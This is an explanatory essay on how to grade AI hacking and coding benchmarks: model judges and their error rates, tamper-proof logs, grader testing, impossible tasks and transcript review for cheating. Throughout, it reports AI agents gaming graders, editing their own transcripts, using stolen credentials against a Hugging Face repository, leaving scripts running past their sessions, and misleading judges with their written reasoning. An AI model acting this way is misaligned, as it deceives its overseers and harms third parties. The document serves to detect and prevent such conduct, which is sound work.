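A successful replay shows that an exploit works, but not how the agent found it or, often, which bug it used. A person or a model has to read the transcript to find out. ExploitGym compared its model judge's verdicts with those of human experts, which makes it possible to estimate how often such a judge is wrong.

### What the judge reads and decides

ExploitGym's judge works from the transcript, the task materials and the tested agent's files. Wang and colleagues made the judge an agent, which can open files and revisit earlier steps, because tracing an exploit takes too many steps for a single model query. The judge decides whether the exploit relied on the assigned vulnerability. This is easier to answer consistently than whether the tested agent "cheated", because the judge can look for a particular piece of code.

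*BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, has a judge first decide whether the agent's improvement was genuine and point to the evidence. If it wasn't genuine, the judge then names the kind of shortcut. For each run, the judge receives what the agent read and wrote, the agent's calls to the evaluator, its final code and its written report. The judge also receives scores that the evaluators recomputed, which are especially useful because they don't depend on the agent's own account.

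A capture-the-flag evaluator could similarly require the judge to quote the step that exploited the bug and the step where the flag first appeared. A person could then check two passages instead of the whole transcript. That saves a lot of reading, since GPT-5.5 made about 375 model calls per task in ExploitGym.

Wang and colleagues normally run two judges in parallel, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, with the same prompt and files. A verdict stands if both judges agree on it, and otherwise a person decides. In use, the judges agreed on 294 of 313 runs (93.9%), and neither was consistently more lenient in the other 19.

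This procedure catches one judge's mistake only when the other judge doesn't make it too. If each judge wrongly passed 7% of bad runs, and their mistakes were independent, both would pass only 0.5% of them. If they always made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 7%. Using models from two companies probably helps, but both judges still read the same transcript under the same instructions.

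Adding a second copy of the same model helps less. In one episode from the July investigation, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under a harmless-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol summarised the transcript for Wijk and colleagues but did not make clear that this was malicious. They then had another GPT-5.6 Sol agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

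### What 58 labelled runs can support

To validate the judges, Wang and colleagues sampled 59 runs across the tested agents and the three kinds of software. Two authors separately labelled whether each exploit reached and triggered the intended vulnerable code, then resolved their disagreements. They dropped one run that neither could decide. The exploit had used the assigned bug in 30 of the remaining 58 runs.

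| | GPT-5.5 judge | Claude Opus 4.6 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 30 runs that used the assigned bug | 30 | 30 |
| Correct on the 28 runs that did not | 28 | 26 |
| False passes observed | 0% | 7.1% |
| Highest false-pass rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence | 10.1% | about 21% |

The last row follows from a short calculation. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a fraction *r* of the runs that used some other bug. The chance that it makes no mistakes on 28 such runs is

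(1 − *r*)²⁸.

The chance of a perfect result falls to 5% when the true false-pass rate, *r*, is 10.1%, and it is lower still at higher rates. The GPT-5.5 judge's perfect record is good evidence against a rate of 20%, but it can't distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 8%. For the other judge, which made two mistakes, the same method gives an upper limit of about 21%.

More labelled runs would narrow the range. A judge would have to correctly reject 59 out of 59 runs that deserve a "no" to lower the upper limit to 5%, and 299 out of 299 to lower it to 1%. Labelling that many runs would take a lot of experts' time, because for each one they must work out how an exploit attacks a real program.

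The uncertainty affects ExploitGym's published scores. Anthropic ran the experiments on Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 using only the Claude judge, which had made both false passes. The judge accepted 157 of Mythos Preview's 226 flags and rejected 69. If it wrongly passes 7% of runs that used another bug, there were about 74 such runs, and about five of the 157 accepted runs should have been rejected. At a rate of 21%, about 18 should have been rejected, and the true number of successes is about 139. That is still more than GPT-5.5's 120, so errors of this size would shrink Mythos Preview's lead but not reverse it.

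Opus 4.6 was also the only judge of its own 36 flags. It rejected 21 of them, so its grading doesn't seem to have been lenient, but nobody has published an independent check of those runs.

The experts' label is also looser than ExploitGym's rule. An exploit that triggers the assigned bug but then gains access another way breaks the rule, yet it still fits the label because it reaches and triggers the intended code. The validation therefore tests whether the judges can recognise the right bug more than whether they can tell if the exploit depended on it.

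A larger problem is that Wang and colleagues didn't build their sample of 58 runs to include agents that tried to deceive the judge, so the 10% limit applies only to ordinary runs like those. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that in 800 runs of web tasks, changing only the agent's stated reasoning made model judges pass more failed runs. The changes misled some judges considerably more than others that were similarly accurate on unaltered runs, so an evaluator can't infer from a good score on honest transcripts that a judge will resist deception.

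### How well judges detect other kinds of cheating

Most other measurements concern reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. They come mainly from coding tasks, but the judge's job is similar, and some of the datasets are much larger than ExploitGym's.

Judges have done best when they could see the cheating in a short piece of finished work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard programming problems with test files that the agents could read and edit. A GPT-5 judge read each problem and the agent's final code, but not the transcript. On problems with clear specifications, it had no known misses and one false alarm, over a legitimate solution with an adjustable parameter.

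This result is less certain than it looks because the 308 submissions used to compare judges contained only 12 confirmed cases. Even if all 12 had come from clear problems, a judge that missed 22% of such cases would have a 5% chance of missing none. People also reviewed only 27 submissions in full, mostly ones that a judge or a test had flagged. Gabor and colleagues spot-checked some of the rest and assumed the others were clean, so they could have overlooked cheating that every method missed.

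Whole transcripts seem harder to judge. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) describes TRACE, a set of 517 coding runs, 249 of them clean. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the runs on request, and software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it assessed each run alone and 63% when it compared runs in groups.

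These are macro F1 scores, not the share of cheating that GPT-5.2 caught. Macro F1 averages how well a judge identifies cheating runs and how well it identifies clean ones, counting both misses and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50% on a set this evenly divided, so 45% is a very poor result.

Comparing runs probably helps because clean runs show the judge what normal work looks like. An evaluator could make the same comparison by running each task several times. But Deshpande and colleagues also found that judges did better when more of the runs in the group were clean. On a task that is accidentally impossible, nearly every passing run involves cheating, so the judge would have few clean passes for comparison.

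The largest of these studies, *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), reports mostly more favourable results. It tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 responses from six public datasets, including TRACE. The best two were right about 93% of the time and wrongly flagged clean responses in only 2% to 4% of cases. But on the two datasets in which agents used tools over many turns, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower for the four strongest models that covered every dataset. This was mostly because they missed more cheating; the share they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. The two datasets also differ from the others in length, subject and labelling, so Quan and colleagues don't claim that tool use caused the drop.

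The two studies' results on TRACE conflict. On the two tool-use datasets together, the small model Qwen 3.5 Flash was right 80% of the time. Even if it made no mistakes on the other dataset, it must have judged at least 64% of the TRACE runs correctly, which is clearly better than GPT-5.2's result on its own. GPT-5.2 is the stronger model, so the difference probably comes from the instructions and the form of the answer. A judge's accuracy figure applies only to one model with one prompt, so changing either means validating the judge again.

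Neither study covers very long runs. Quan and colleagues left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens (roughly 25,000 English words), while many of the July agents' transcripts ran to millions of tokens. For long transcripts, a model can first pick out suspicious passages so that the judge reads only those. Quan and colleagues measured how often a judge rates a random cheating response as more suspicious than a random clean one. For Qwen 3.5 Flash, this was 97.7% with the full transcript and 95.8% with passages it had picked itself. It fell to 87.9% when a weaker model picked the passages, so using a weaker model to save money on this step can make the judge less accurate.

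### A record the agent cannot change

All these measurements assume that the transcript is accurate. Wijk and colleagues found alterations, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, and they couldn't rule out subtler ones. A judge that reasons correctly from an altered transcript can still reach the wrong verdict.

The first fix is to keep the transcript outside the agent's environment. Software on a separate machine that the agent cannot access should record the transcript in an append-only store, which accepts new entries but no changes or deletions.

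A chain of hashes makes later changes visible. The recording software stores each entry with a hash computed from that entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Changing an old entry changes every hash after it. The evaluator regularly copies the latest hash to a separate system, and if the chain no longer produces that hash, someone has edited the record.

This protects an entry only after the software has written it. If the recording software gets its data from a program the agent controls, it will preserve any false report that program sends. The evaluator therefore needs other sources to compare with the transcript. The target can log each read of the flag, and a device between the workspace and the target can log the connections.

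| Transcript | Target's log | Network log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attacks the target and gets the flag | Something read the flag at that moment | Matching connection | A real capture, though perhaps through the wrong bug |
| The agent attacks the target and gets the flag | Nothing read the flag | With or without a connection | The flag came from elsewhere, or the target's log failed |
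| The flag appears without an attack | Nothing read the flag | No connection | The agent recovered the flag or found a copy |
| No sign of an attack | Something read the flag | Connection | The transcript is incomplete or false |

ExploitGym's design suits this kind of logging. The helper program that reads the flag could report each use, and in the Linux tasks the computer hosting the target could record every read of the flag's disk. If an agent submits a correct flag but the logs contain no read of it, a simple program can report the mismatch without a model interpreting anything.

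The reports have to leave the target immediately, because an agent that has broken in may be able to change whatever is stored there. Sending the report before releasing the flag is safest. The logs don't identify which bug the agent used, so the judge still has to work that out.

An evaluator can compare logs only if they show when each event happened. The transcripts OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had no timestamps for individual actions, and the company said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators estimated the timestamps and checked their method against 20 exact ones. Most of the transcripts were also missing short stretches of activity. An evaluator can avoid both problems by timestamping every log from the same clock and making sure a restart never removes earlier entries.

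### The case against checking the method

If nobody reads the transcript, an agent gains nothing by falsifying it. On this view, checks on the method create the dishonesty they are supposed to detect, and the July agents are the best example. They mistakenly believed there was a judge, which kept many of them from relying on recovered flags and led them to focus much of their effort on the transcript. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in changing their transcripts, and a looser count put the share at about half. When the agents gave a reason, it was always to get past the automated scorer, not to mislead people.

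A grader that checks only the flag would also pass the false runs that a judge wrongly accepts. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an agent can really break into 20% of the targets and compute the flag for all the others. If the grader only compares flags, 20% of the passes are genuine. Adding a judge that accepts every genuine run and 10% of the false ones raises this to 71%. If the judge accepts half of the false runs, the figure is still 33%. So even a judge that misses many false runs can improve the score, as long as it rejects few genuine ones.

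The false passes that get through a judge are likely to be the best disguised, while a computed flag in an honest transcript is easy to identify afterwards. The July agents' search for a way past the judge also did harm outside the test. If they had known that only the flag counted, many would probably have submitted a computed flag on the first night and stopped. OpenAI's scores would have been worthless, but the agents would have had much less reason to break into Hugging Face.

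Nobody has run the same agents under both descriptions of the grader, so it is unclear how much of their behaviour came from believing there was a judge. Some of the agents given impossible tasks would probably have looked for ways to cheat under any grader.

Dropping the judge wouldn't remove the motive to falsify the transcript, because an evaluator who compares flags during the test and reads transcripts later gives an agent the same motive if the agent expects this. The evaluator can do more by removing the opportunity. Random flags leave an agent no computed flag to disguise, and if there are independent logs, changing the transcript is no longer enough. Replaying the exploit also avoids the problem.

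### How much of the grader to publish

Publishing details of the judge has benefits, even though secrecy might seem safer after the July agents learned about the judge from ExploitGym's paper. Other researchers can't assess ExploitGym's scores without knowing what counted as a success, and the calculation from the 58 runs is possible only because Wang and colleagues published their validation.

Kerckhoffs's rule gives only partial guidance here. It works for flags because only a random key needs to be secret. A model judge has no such key, so anyone who has its exact prompt and the same model can test in private what it will accept.

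A reasonable compromise is to publish the question the judge answers, the kinds of evidence it receives and its measured error rates, but keep the exact prompt private while the benchmark is in use. Outside reviewers could still inspect the prompt under an agreement, but other groups can't reproduce the scores exactly until the evaluator releases the prompt.

Secrecy won't stop a determined agent from looking for the details, as the July agents did. The judge should withstand an agent that knows its general design, whatever the evaluator publishes.

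The description should also be accurate, unlike the one in OpenAI's instructions to its agents. An evaluator who leaves out part of a published grader should change the instructions to match, or at least report the difference with the scores.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an evaluator has to decide whether the judge should see it. The July agents openly discussed their plans to cheat, and Wijk and colleagues noticed that they seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, even though a judge with the full transcript could have read it. A judge that saw an agent work out a flag from the formula would need little other evidence.

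*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes cases in which a model's written reasoning doesn't mention the shortcut it is taking, which makes the cheating hard to catch by reading the text. Reasoning can also mislead a judge, and *Gaming the Judge* measured how often this produces false passes. Warning judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the extra false passes but didn't eliminate them. For OpenAI's o4-mini, misleading reasoning raised the false-pass rate by 7.5 percentage points without the warning and by 3 with it. Greater resistance to misleading reasoning often meant rejecting more runs that had succeeded.

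Removing the reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect either. When Quan and colleagues removed it, one small judge's score for ranking cheating above clean work rose from 77.9% to 84.9% on the measure described earlier. Another judge's score fell slightly, from 97.7% to 95.0%, and a third's didn't change.

These results support using the agent's reasoning to look for cheating, but not to rule it out. The judge should first decide from the agent's actions, their results and the independent logs whether the exploit produced the flag. It can then read the reasoning for signs that the flag came from elsewhere and look for matching actions. The judge should never pass a run just because the agent claims it used the assigned bug. It also shouldn't fail a run just because the agent briefly thought about cheating, since an honest agent may consider a shortcut and reject it.

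Training is different because the judge's verdict changes the model. If a developer rewards runs that satisfy the judge, training favours cheating that the judge misses, even if the model isn't trying to deceive it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on programming tasks with a known loophole and penalised it whenever a judge detected cheating. In most training runs, the model still learned to cheat, in ways the judge tended to miss.

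They compared this with an artificial judge that had the right answers but reversed some of them at random. At 70% accuracy, it worked as well as or better than real judges that had been at least that accurate before training. The model can learn to exploit a real judge's mistakes because they recur, but it can't do this with random ones. A validation like ExploitGym's, which uses ordinary runs and a fixed judge, would therefore be a poor guide to how the same judge would perform in training.

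The model in that experiment produced no written reasoning, so the judge saw only its answers. Judging the reasoning during training is also risky. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating sometimes failed to stop the cheating and taught the model to obscure its reasoning. Evaluators would then lose one of their best sources of evidence. OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues suggest may be why the July agents did not disguise theirs.

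Developers can easily make an evaluation part of training by accident. If they use a benchmark's judge to reward a model, or try many training methods and keep the one with the highest score, they are selecting for models that satisfy that judge. In either case, they should keep a second judge, with a different model and prompt, that they don't use for training or for choosing between models.

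## Testing a grader before it is used

Before running any agent, an evaluator can find many grading faults by giving the grader submissions whose correct verdicts she already knows. She also has to test the tasks, because even a perfect grader can't produce a meaningful score for a target that nobody can break into.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) treats these as two conditions. A benchmark has outcome validity if the grader records a success exactly when the agent has solved the task. It has task validity if an agent can solve the task exactly when it has the skill under test. In the library task, a grader that accepted any string starting with "FLAG" would break outcome validity. A copy of the flag in the agent's workspace would break task validity, and so would a search box with no exploitable fault.

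Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. Some of the errors were very large:

| Benchmark | Fault | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents could overwrite the tests | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
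| τ-bench (airline customer service) | On requests the agent should refuse, the grader checked only that nothing had changed | An agent that did nothing scored 38% |
| CVE-Bench (web attacks) | The grader looked for a command in a log without checking that it had run | Scores 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
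| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | Websites had changed since the benchmark's release | Score of a leading agent 28 points too low |

The first two figures measure what an agent could gain by exploiting the fault, not how much the fault had inflated published scores. Still, the do-nothing agent scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by a real agent built on GPT-4o. A designer could have found that fault in minutes by running an agent that did nothing.

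### Seven submissions with known verdicts

The evaluator should make each of these submissions on a fresh target, with the settings she plans to use in the real evaluation.

| Step | Submission | Expected verdict | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Fail | The grader passes runs by default |
| 2 | A random string in the right format | Fail | The grader checks only the format |
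| 3 | The true flag from another task | Fail, with an alert | Tasks share a flag |
| 4 | The true flag from an earlier run of the same task | Fail, with an alert | The flag never changes |
| 5 | A flag computed from the published code and default settings | Fail | Outsiders can predict the flag |
| 6 | The flag captured by a reference exploit | Pass | The grader rejects genuine solutions, or the target is broken |
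| 7 | A wrong flag while the grader crashes, then while it hangs | Error, then a fail when graded again | A broken grader awards a pass or loses the run |

A grader that rejected everything would get the first five steps right, so it is essential to test a reference exploit, an attack the designer already knows works. A script should run the exploit from beginning to end. If it works only sometimes, she should repeat it until it passes or has failed often enough for her to suspect a fault.

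When a task has no reference exploit, the evaluator can build a test version of the target that runs any command it receives. If she can use it to read the flag and get a pass, the flag, the network connection and the grader all work. She still won't know whether anyone can exploit the real target.

Someone who didn't write the flag software should carry out step 5, using only what an outsider could obtain. The author knows where the secret is supposed to be and may not think to try the value in the documentation. The tester should also try to start the software without a key, which should produce an error.

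Each task should go through all seven steps, because a fault may affect only one target. For 100 tasks that means 700 short runs, which need no model unless the grader includes a model judge.

### An invented grader with a default seed

Suppose the evaluator has built 40 tasks like the library one. Her software computes each flag with HMAC from a seed, the task's name and the run number. It is meant to read the seed from a settings file, but she has forgotten to set one, so it uses an example seed from the documentation without warning her.

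The grader rejects an empty submission, a random string, a flag from another task, and a flag from yesterday's run. It rejects the last two because the task name or run number is different. After these four tests, the flags seem sound because they all differ and look random, but HMAC's output looks random whatever the seed is.

For step 5, a colleague downloads the public code, uses the default example seed to compute the flag for run 12 of the library task, and submits it. The grader passes the flag even though she hasn't attacked anything, which shows that the grader still uses the default seed.

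The evaluator puts a random seed on the grader's machine and starts again from step 1. The grader now rejects the colleague's flag, but it also rejects the flag that the reference exploit captures. The program that sets up the targets runs on a different machine and still uses the example seed, so every flag on the targets differs from the one the grader accepts. If she had repeated only step 5, she would have missed this and released a benchmark that no agent could pass.

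She removes the example seed from the code, gives both machines the same random seed, and gets the right verdicts on steps 1 to 6. In step 7 she stops the grader during a run, and the run disappears from the results. She changes the software so that it keeps the submission and grades it later.

Step 5 would probably have caught the default seed in OpenAI's installation too.

### Comparing the deployed grader with the published one

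A grader can get all those verdicts right and still differ from the grader described in the benchmark's paper. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's grader ran without ExploitGym's model judge. To detect such a difference, an evaluator needs test runs that only the missing stage would reject.

| Test run | Published ExploitGym grader | Grader that only compares flags |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flag | Fail | Fail |
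| Correct flag from the evaluator's own records, with no attack in the transcript | Fail | Pass |
| Correct flag captured through a different bug | Fail | Pass |
| Correct flag captured through the assigned bug | Pass | Pass |

The two graders agree on the obvious tests, a wrong answer and a proper solution. The test in the second row is the easiest way to tell them apart, because the evaluator only has to copy a flag from her records and needs no exploit.

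The published procedure also sends a run to a human reviewer when its two judges disagree. An evaluator can test this by replacing one judge with a program that always gives the opposite of the other judge's answer. Every run should then reach a human reviewer.

An even safer design has each stage record its own verdict, requires all of them for a pass, and reports an error if any is missing. An installation without the judge would then produce no passes, and somebody would notice on the first day.

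The conditions of the run need the same comparison. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues gave each agent one two-hour attempt and sent network traffic through a proxy that allowed only approved package sources and the tools needed to build V8. An evaluator may have good reasons to change either condition, but she should report each change beside the score, because a score from a run of several days isn't comparable with the published one.

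### Screening for tasks that cannot be solved

Wang and colleagues checked that each input triggered its bug. For the browser tasks, they kept the 185 of 403 candidates that passed validation. This check shows that the bug exists, but not that anyone can use it to run code. They say that they don't have reference exploits for all the tasks because exploits are so hard to write, and that some failures may come from bugs that nobody could exploit. Some tasks do come with working exploits, including the Linux tasks taken from Google's kernelCTF programme.

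An evaluator can screen the other tasks in stages:

1. Run the triggering input against the exact build and settings that agents will face.
2. Use the test version of the target to check that an agent able to run code could reach the flag.
3. Look for a successful exploit from an earlier run, and confirm that it used the assigned bug.
4. Ask an expert to assess what remains and record why each bug does or doesn't seem exploitable.

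Earlier runs already show that many tasks are solvable. Across all of Wang and colleagues' experiments, including some six-hour runs, agents produced successful exploits for 239 of the 898 tasks with the usual defences off. When the agents retried the tasks they had solved with the defences on, they succeeded on 69. A successful run is therefore evidence that a task can be solved under the settings used in that run, but not under other settings.

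A pass doesn't prove that a task can be solved as intended, because the agent may have found another way. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular update time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly. Training rewarded this, so the task looked solvable in the results even though it was impossible as intended.

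It is just as easy to discard a task that can be solved. In one V8 task, the triggering input crashed only a debugging version of the program. On the version the agent had to attack, it caused a harmless error message. A screen that required a crash on that version would have discarded the task, even though GPT-5.4 turned the bug into a full exploit with the defences off. Models also make this mistake. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had decided a bug was unexploitable.

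### Tasks that remain unsettled

Repeated failure can't prove that a task is impossible. An agent with a 3% chance of success per attempt would still fail all of 100 independent attempts about 5% of the time. A better model may also succeed where every earlier one failed.

Deleting every unsolved task would also distort the score. An agent that solves 350 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks scores 39%. If the evaluator removes the 198 tasks that no model solved in OpenAI's evaluations, the same agent scores 50%, and the benchmark can no longer show when a model first solves one of the removed tasks.

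An evaluator should group unsettled tasks, report their results separately, and move a task to the main set once someone produces a verified exploit. Unsettled tasks also shouldn't get the longest runs. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the message board and the attack on Hugging Face as their tasks got harder and they spent longer reasoning. For runs of several days, the evaluator should start with tasks she knows someone can solve.

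### What ImpossibleBench measured

Some researchers make tasks impossible on purpose, so that any pass must come from cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this with two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. It keeps each written specification but changes the tests to contradict it. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong answer, and in the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different answers for the same input.

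Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues then ran the altered tests against the original correct fix and an empty one, both of which should fail. They removed the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting changes that let either fix pass, which left 349 tasks in each version. They couldn't check the 103 LiveCodeBench problems this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

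The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions were to leave them unchanged and to stop if a test contradicted the specification. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, and OpenAI's o3 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, so a cheating rate measured on one kind of task does not reliably predict the rate on another.

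These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave very differently. In Luo and colleagues' study of ordinary coding runs, cheating rates rose and then fell sharply from one model to the next.

Changes to the setup had large effects:

| Change | Tasks | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%; o3 fell from over 85% to 33% |
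| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%; Opus 4.1 fell from 55% to 50% |
| Several submissions with feedback instead of one | Conflicting SWE-bench | The average rose from 33% to 38% |
| Hidden tests | SWE-bench | Fell to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%; o3 fell from 49% to 12%; Opus 4.1 changed much less |

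Some of the passes under loose instructions are debatable. The loosest version told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so an agent that chose the tests broke one instruction to follow the other. An agent that did so under the strict version had no such excuse. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, recommend stating clear rules in the task instructions. These results support that recommendation, though rules helped much less on the longer SWE-bench tasks.

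Impossible tasks can also test a model judge, since any pass must be cheating. Claude Opus 4 caught only 57% to 65% of the cheating on the SWE-bench tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50%. On the LiveCodeBench problems, both caught 86% to 89%. In one case, Opus 4 accepted an agent's claim that it had broken the specification to keep the program compatible with older versions.

### Letting an agent report that a task is unsolvable

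The option to stop worked for OpenAI's models even though the instructions already told agents to stop when they found a faulty test. In the standard setup, an agent that tried to stop got a message about its failed tests and had to continue. The new option let it end the run immediately by submitting a fixed phrase. An ordinary capture-the-flag task resembles the standard setup because the agent can only return a flag or keep going until time runs out.

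A similar option might have kept some of the July agents from looking for ways to cheat. Nobody has tested this with the highly persistent model behind most of that activity, and the weak effect on Opus 4.1 shows that it doesn't work equally well for every model.

If an agent passes by correctly reporting that a task is impossible, it can collect points by calling every task impossible, much as the do-nothing agent scored points on τ-bench. It's better to record "reported unsolvable" as a separate outcome that earns no credit. The evaluator can then count false reports on tasks with a reference exploit, since those tasks are known to be solvable.

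The option may also lower scores, because some models already give up too early. Zhong and colleagues found only a small loss on ordinary coding tasks, but the loss could be larger on exploits that take hours of failed attempts. An evaluator who needs to measure the most a model can do could restart any run that ends with such a report and give the agent the expert's reasons for thinking the bug is exploitable.

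### Impossible capture-the-flag tasks

The ImpossibleBench idea needs adapting for capture-the-flag tests. Agents in ExploitGym often broke in through a bug other than the assigned one, so an agent given a target with the assigned bug fixed might still pass through a real attack.

A tester can ensure that no attack on the target produces the flag by never putting the flag there. The software creates a random flag and stores it only in the grader's records. If an agent still submits the flag, it has either worked out how the software generates flags or obtained the flag from the grader's side. With ExploitGym's default seed, an agent could have passed such a task without interacting with the target.

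This tests the grader more than the agent's honesty. An agent can pass ImpossibleBench's tasks only by cheating, so the agent's pass rate shows how often it cheats. With a sound capture-the-flag grader, even an agent that spends the whole run trying to cheat will fail, so someone has to read the transcript to find the attempts.

An impossible task also gives an agent a reason to attack things outside the target, which is the danger that solvability screening is meant to reduce. The evaluator should therefore use only a few impossible tasks, keep them short, monitor them closely and give the agent a way to stop. These tasks should not count toward the score.

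### Attacking a copy of the grader

The seven submissions can reveal only faults that someone has thought of. To find others, the evaluator can ask people or agents to try to pass without solving the task. They should work on an isolated copy with its own keys, no internet access and no services shared with real runs. The evaluator should give them the paper, the public code and the grader's code, because agents may learn more about a grader than she expects.

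The July agents left scripts that kept running after the agents' runs had ended and posted information about the scorer to the message board. One script revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The fix is to shut down the agent's workspace before grading begins. To test this fix, the evaluator can leave a harmless process running when she submits a flag and check that it has stopped before the grader starts.

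A successful review proves that the grader has a flaw, because anyone can repeat the false pass, and the reviewers can try again after the repair. The review may not take long. Wijk and colleagues report that the July agents had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. Nobody had asked them to look for one, so agents with the same public information would have had a good chance of finding it in a day's review before the evaluation began.

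A review that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose that a fraction *f* of graders have a serious flaw, and that a review finds an existing flaw with probability *d*. After a clean review, the chance that the grader is still flawed is

*f*(1 − *d*) / (*f*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *f*).

If 70% of graders are flawed, roughly what Zhu and colleagues found for each kind of validity, and a review catches half of them, a grader that passes the review still has a 54% chance of being flawed. This assumes the review passes every sound grader. Even if the review catches 90% of flawed graders, the chance is 19%.

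Zhu and colleagues' own assessments missed ways for agents to reach the answers in Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. They found no vulnerabilities in either benchmark's implementation and judged that agents couldn't reach the answers, but a Cybench solution had leaked and SWE-bench's Git history contained the fixes.

An evaluator can estimate *d* by planting flaws in the copy without telling the reviewers. If they find six out of ten, they probably miss many real flaws as well. The estimate is probably optimistic, because she can plant only the kinds of flaw she already knows about. A stronger model may find flaws that earlier reviewers missed, so she should repeat the review with each new model before evaluating it.

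## Finding cheated runs and reporting the score

Even a careful review can miss a flaw in the grader, so an evaluator should also check the finished runs before publishing a score. She can start with a simple program that scans every run for signs of cheating, then have a language model search the transcripts. People then read whatever either one flags, plus a random sample of the other runs.

### Signs a program can check

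The clearest warning of a cheated run is a correct flag when the network log has no record of the agent contacting the target. Either the agent got the flag somewhere else or the log is incomplete.

The program can also find where the flag first appears in the transcript. In an honest run, this is normally in the output of a command that attacked the target. If the flag first appears in a command the agent wrote, or in the output of a command that touched only the agent's workspace, someone should read the transcript. Some of these runs will be honest solutions to cryptography puzzles.

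Identical solutions in runs that should have been isolated suggest that agents shared them. Comparing hashes of the submitted exploits is quick but finds only exact copies, so the program should also look for long passages of matching code. The July agents shared ready-made bundles of code on their message board, which could leave the same passages in many transcripts. But two runs of one model may produce the same ten-line script independently, so a match is stronger evidence when the code is long or contains an arbitrary choice, such as an odd variable name.

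In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps and checking cases where a model solved much harder tasks while failing easier ones.

An unexpected jump in the score is another reason to check for cheating. *CTFusion* (2026) describes tests of D-CIPHER, a hacking agent, on NYU CTF Bench, a set of old competition challenges. A version with web access solved 24.07% of the problems, compared with 12.59% for the original. When the researchers read the logs to find out why, they counted 71 attempts at cheating. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a published write-up.

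### CAISI's transcript search tool

Simple programs miss behaviour that can take many forms. Dubois and colleagues tried to find runs in which a model had refused a capture-the-flag task by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed those that used other words. A search for words such as "cheat" would have the same weakness.

CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it built a search tool around language models. As CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains, each reviewing model receives three things:

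- A list of the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for anything new.
- The full transcript, including the agent's tool calls and their output.
- Facts about the task, such as the original score and the intended solution.

Three models review each transcript. For each suspected case of cheating, each model records the category, its confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the relevant message numbers. It also records whether the cheating led directly to a pass. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

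CAISI started with what it calls "overzealous" reviewing models, which flagged, for example, any internet search or any success that differed from the expected solution. People then read the flagged runs and tightened the rules. This order makes sense because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a run that the models missed. Disagreements between the models helped CAISI find unclear rules.

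The models often couldn't determine from the transcript whether the agent had passed, so CAISI gave them the score. Without the intended solutions, they also raised many false alarms on capture-the-flag tasks, where designers hide flags in many different places. They became significantly more reliable once they had those solutions.

The tool found the successful cheating described earlier and many more failed attempts. Some models tried to guess the flag in most of their Cybench runs.

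Nobody knows how many cheated runs the tool missed, and CAISI hasn't published the tool's catch rate, the share of cheated runs it finds. CAISI had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, which guards against false alarms, but it warns that the tool may have missed others. Hamin and Edelman therefore call their percentages of cheated logs lower bounds.

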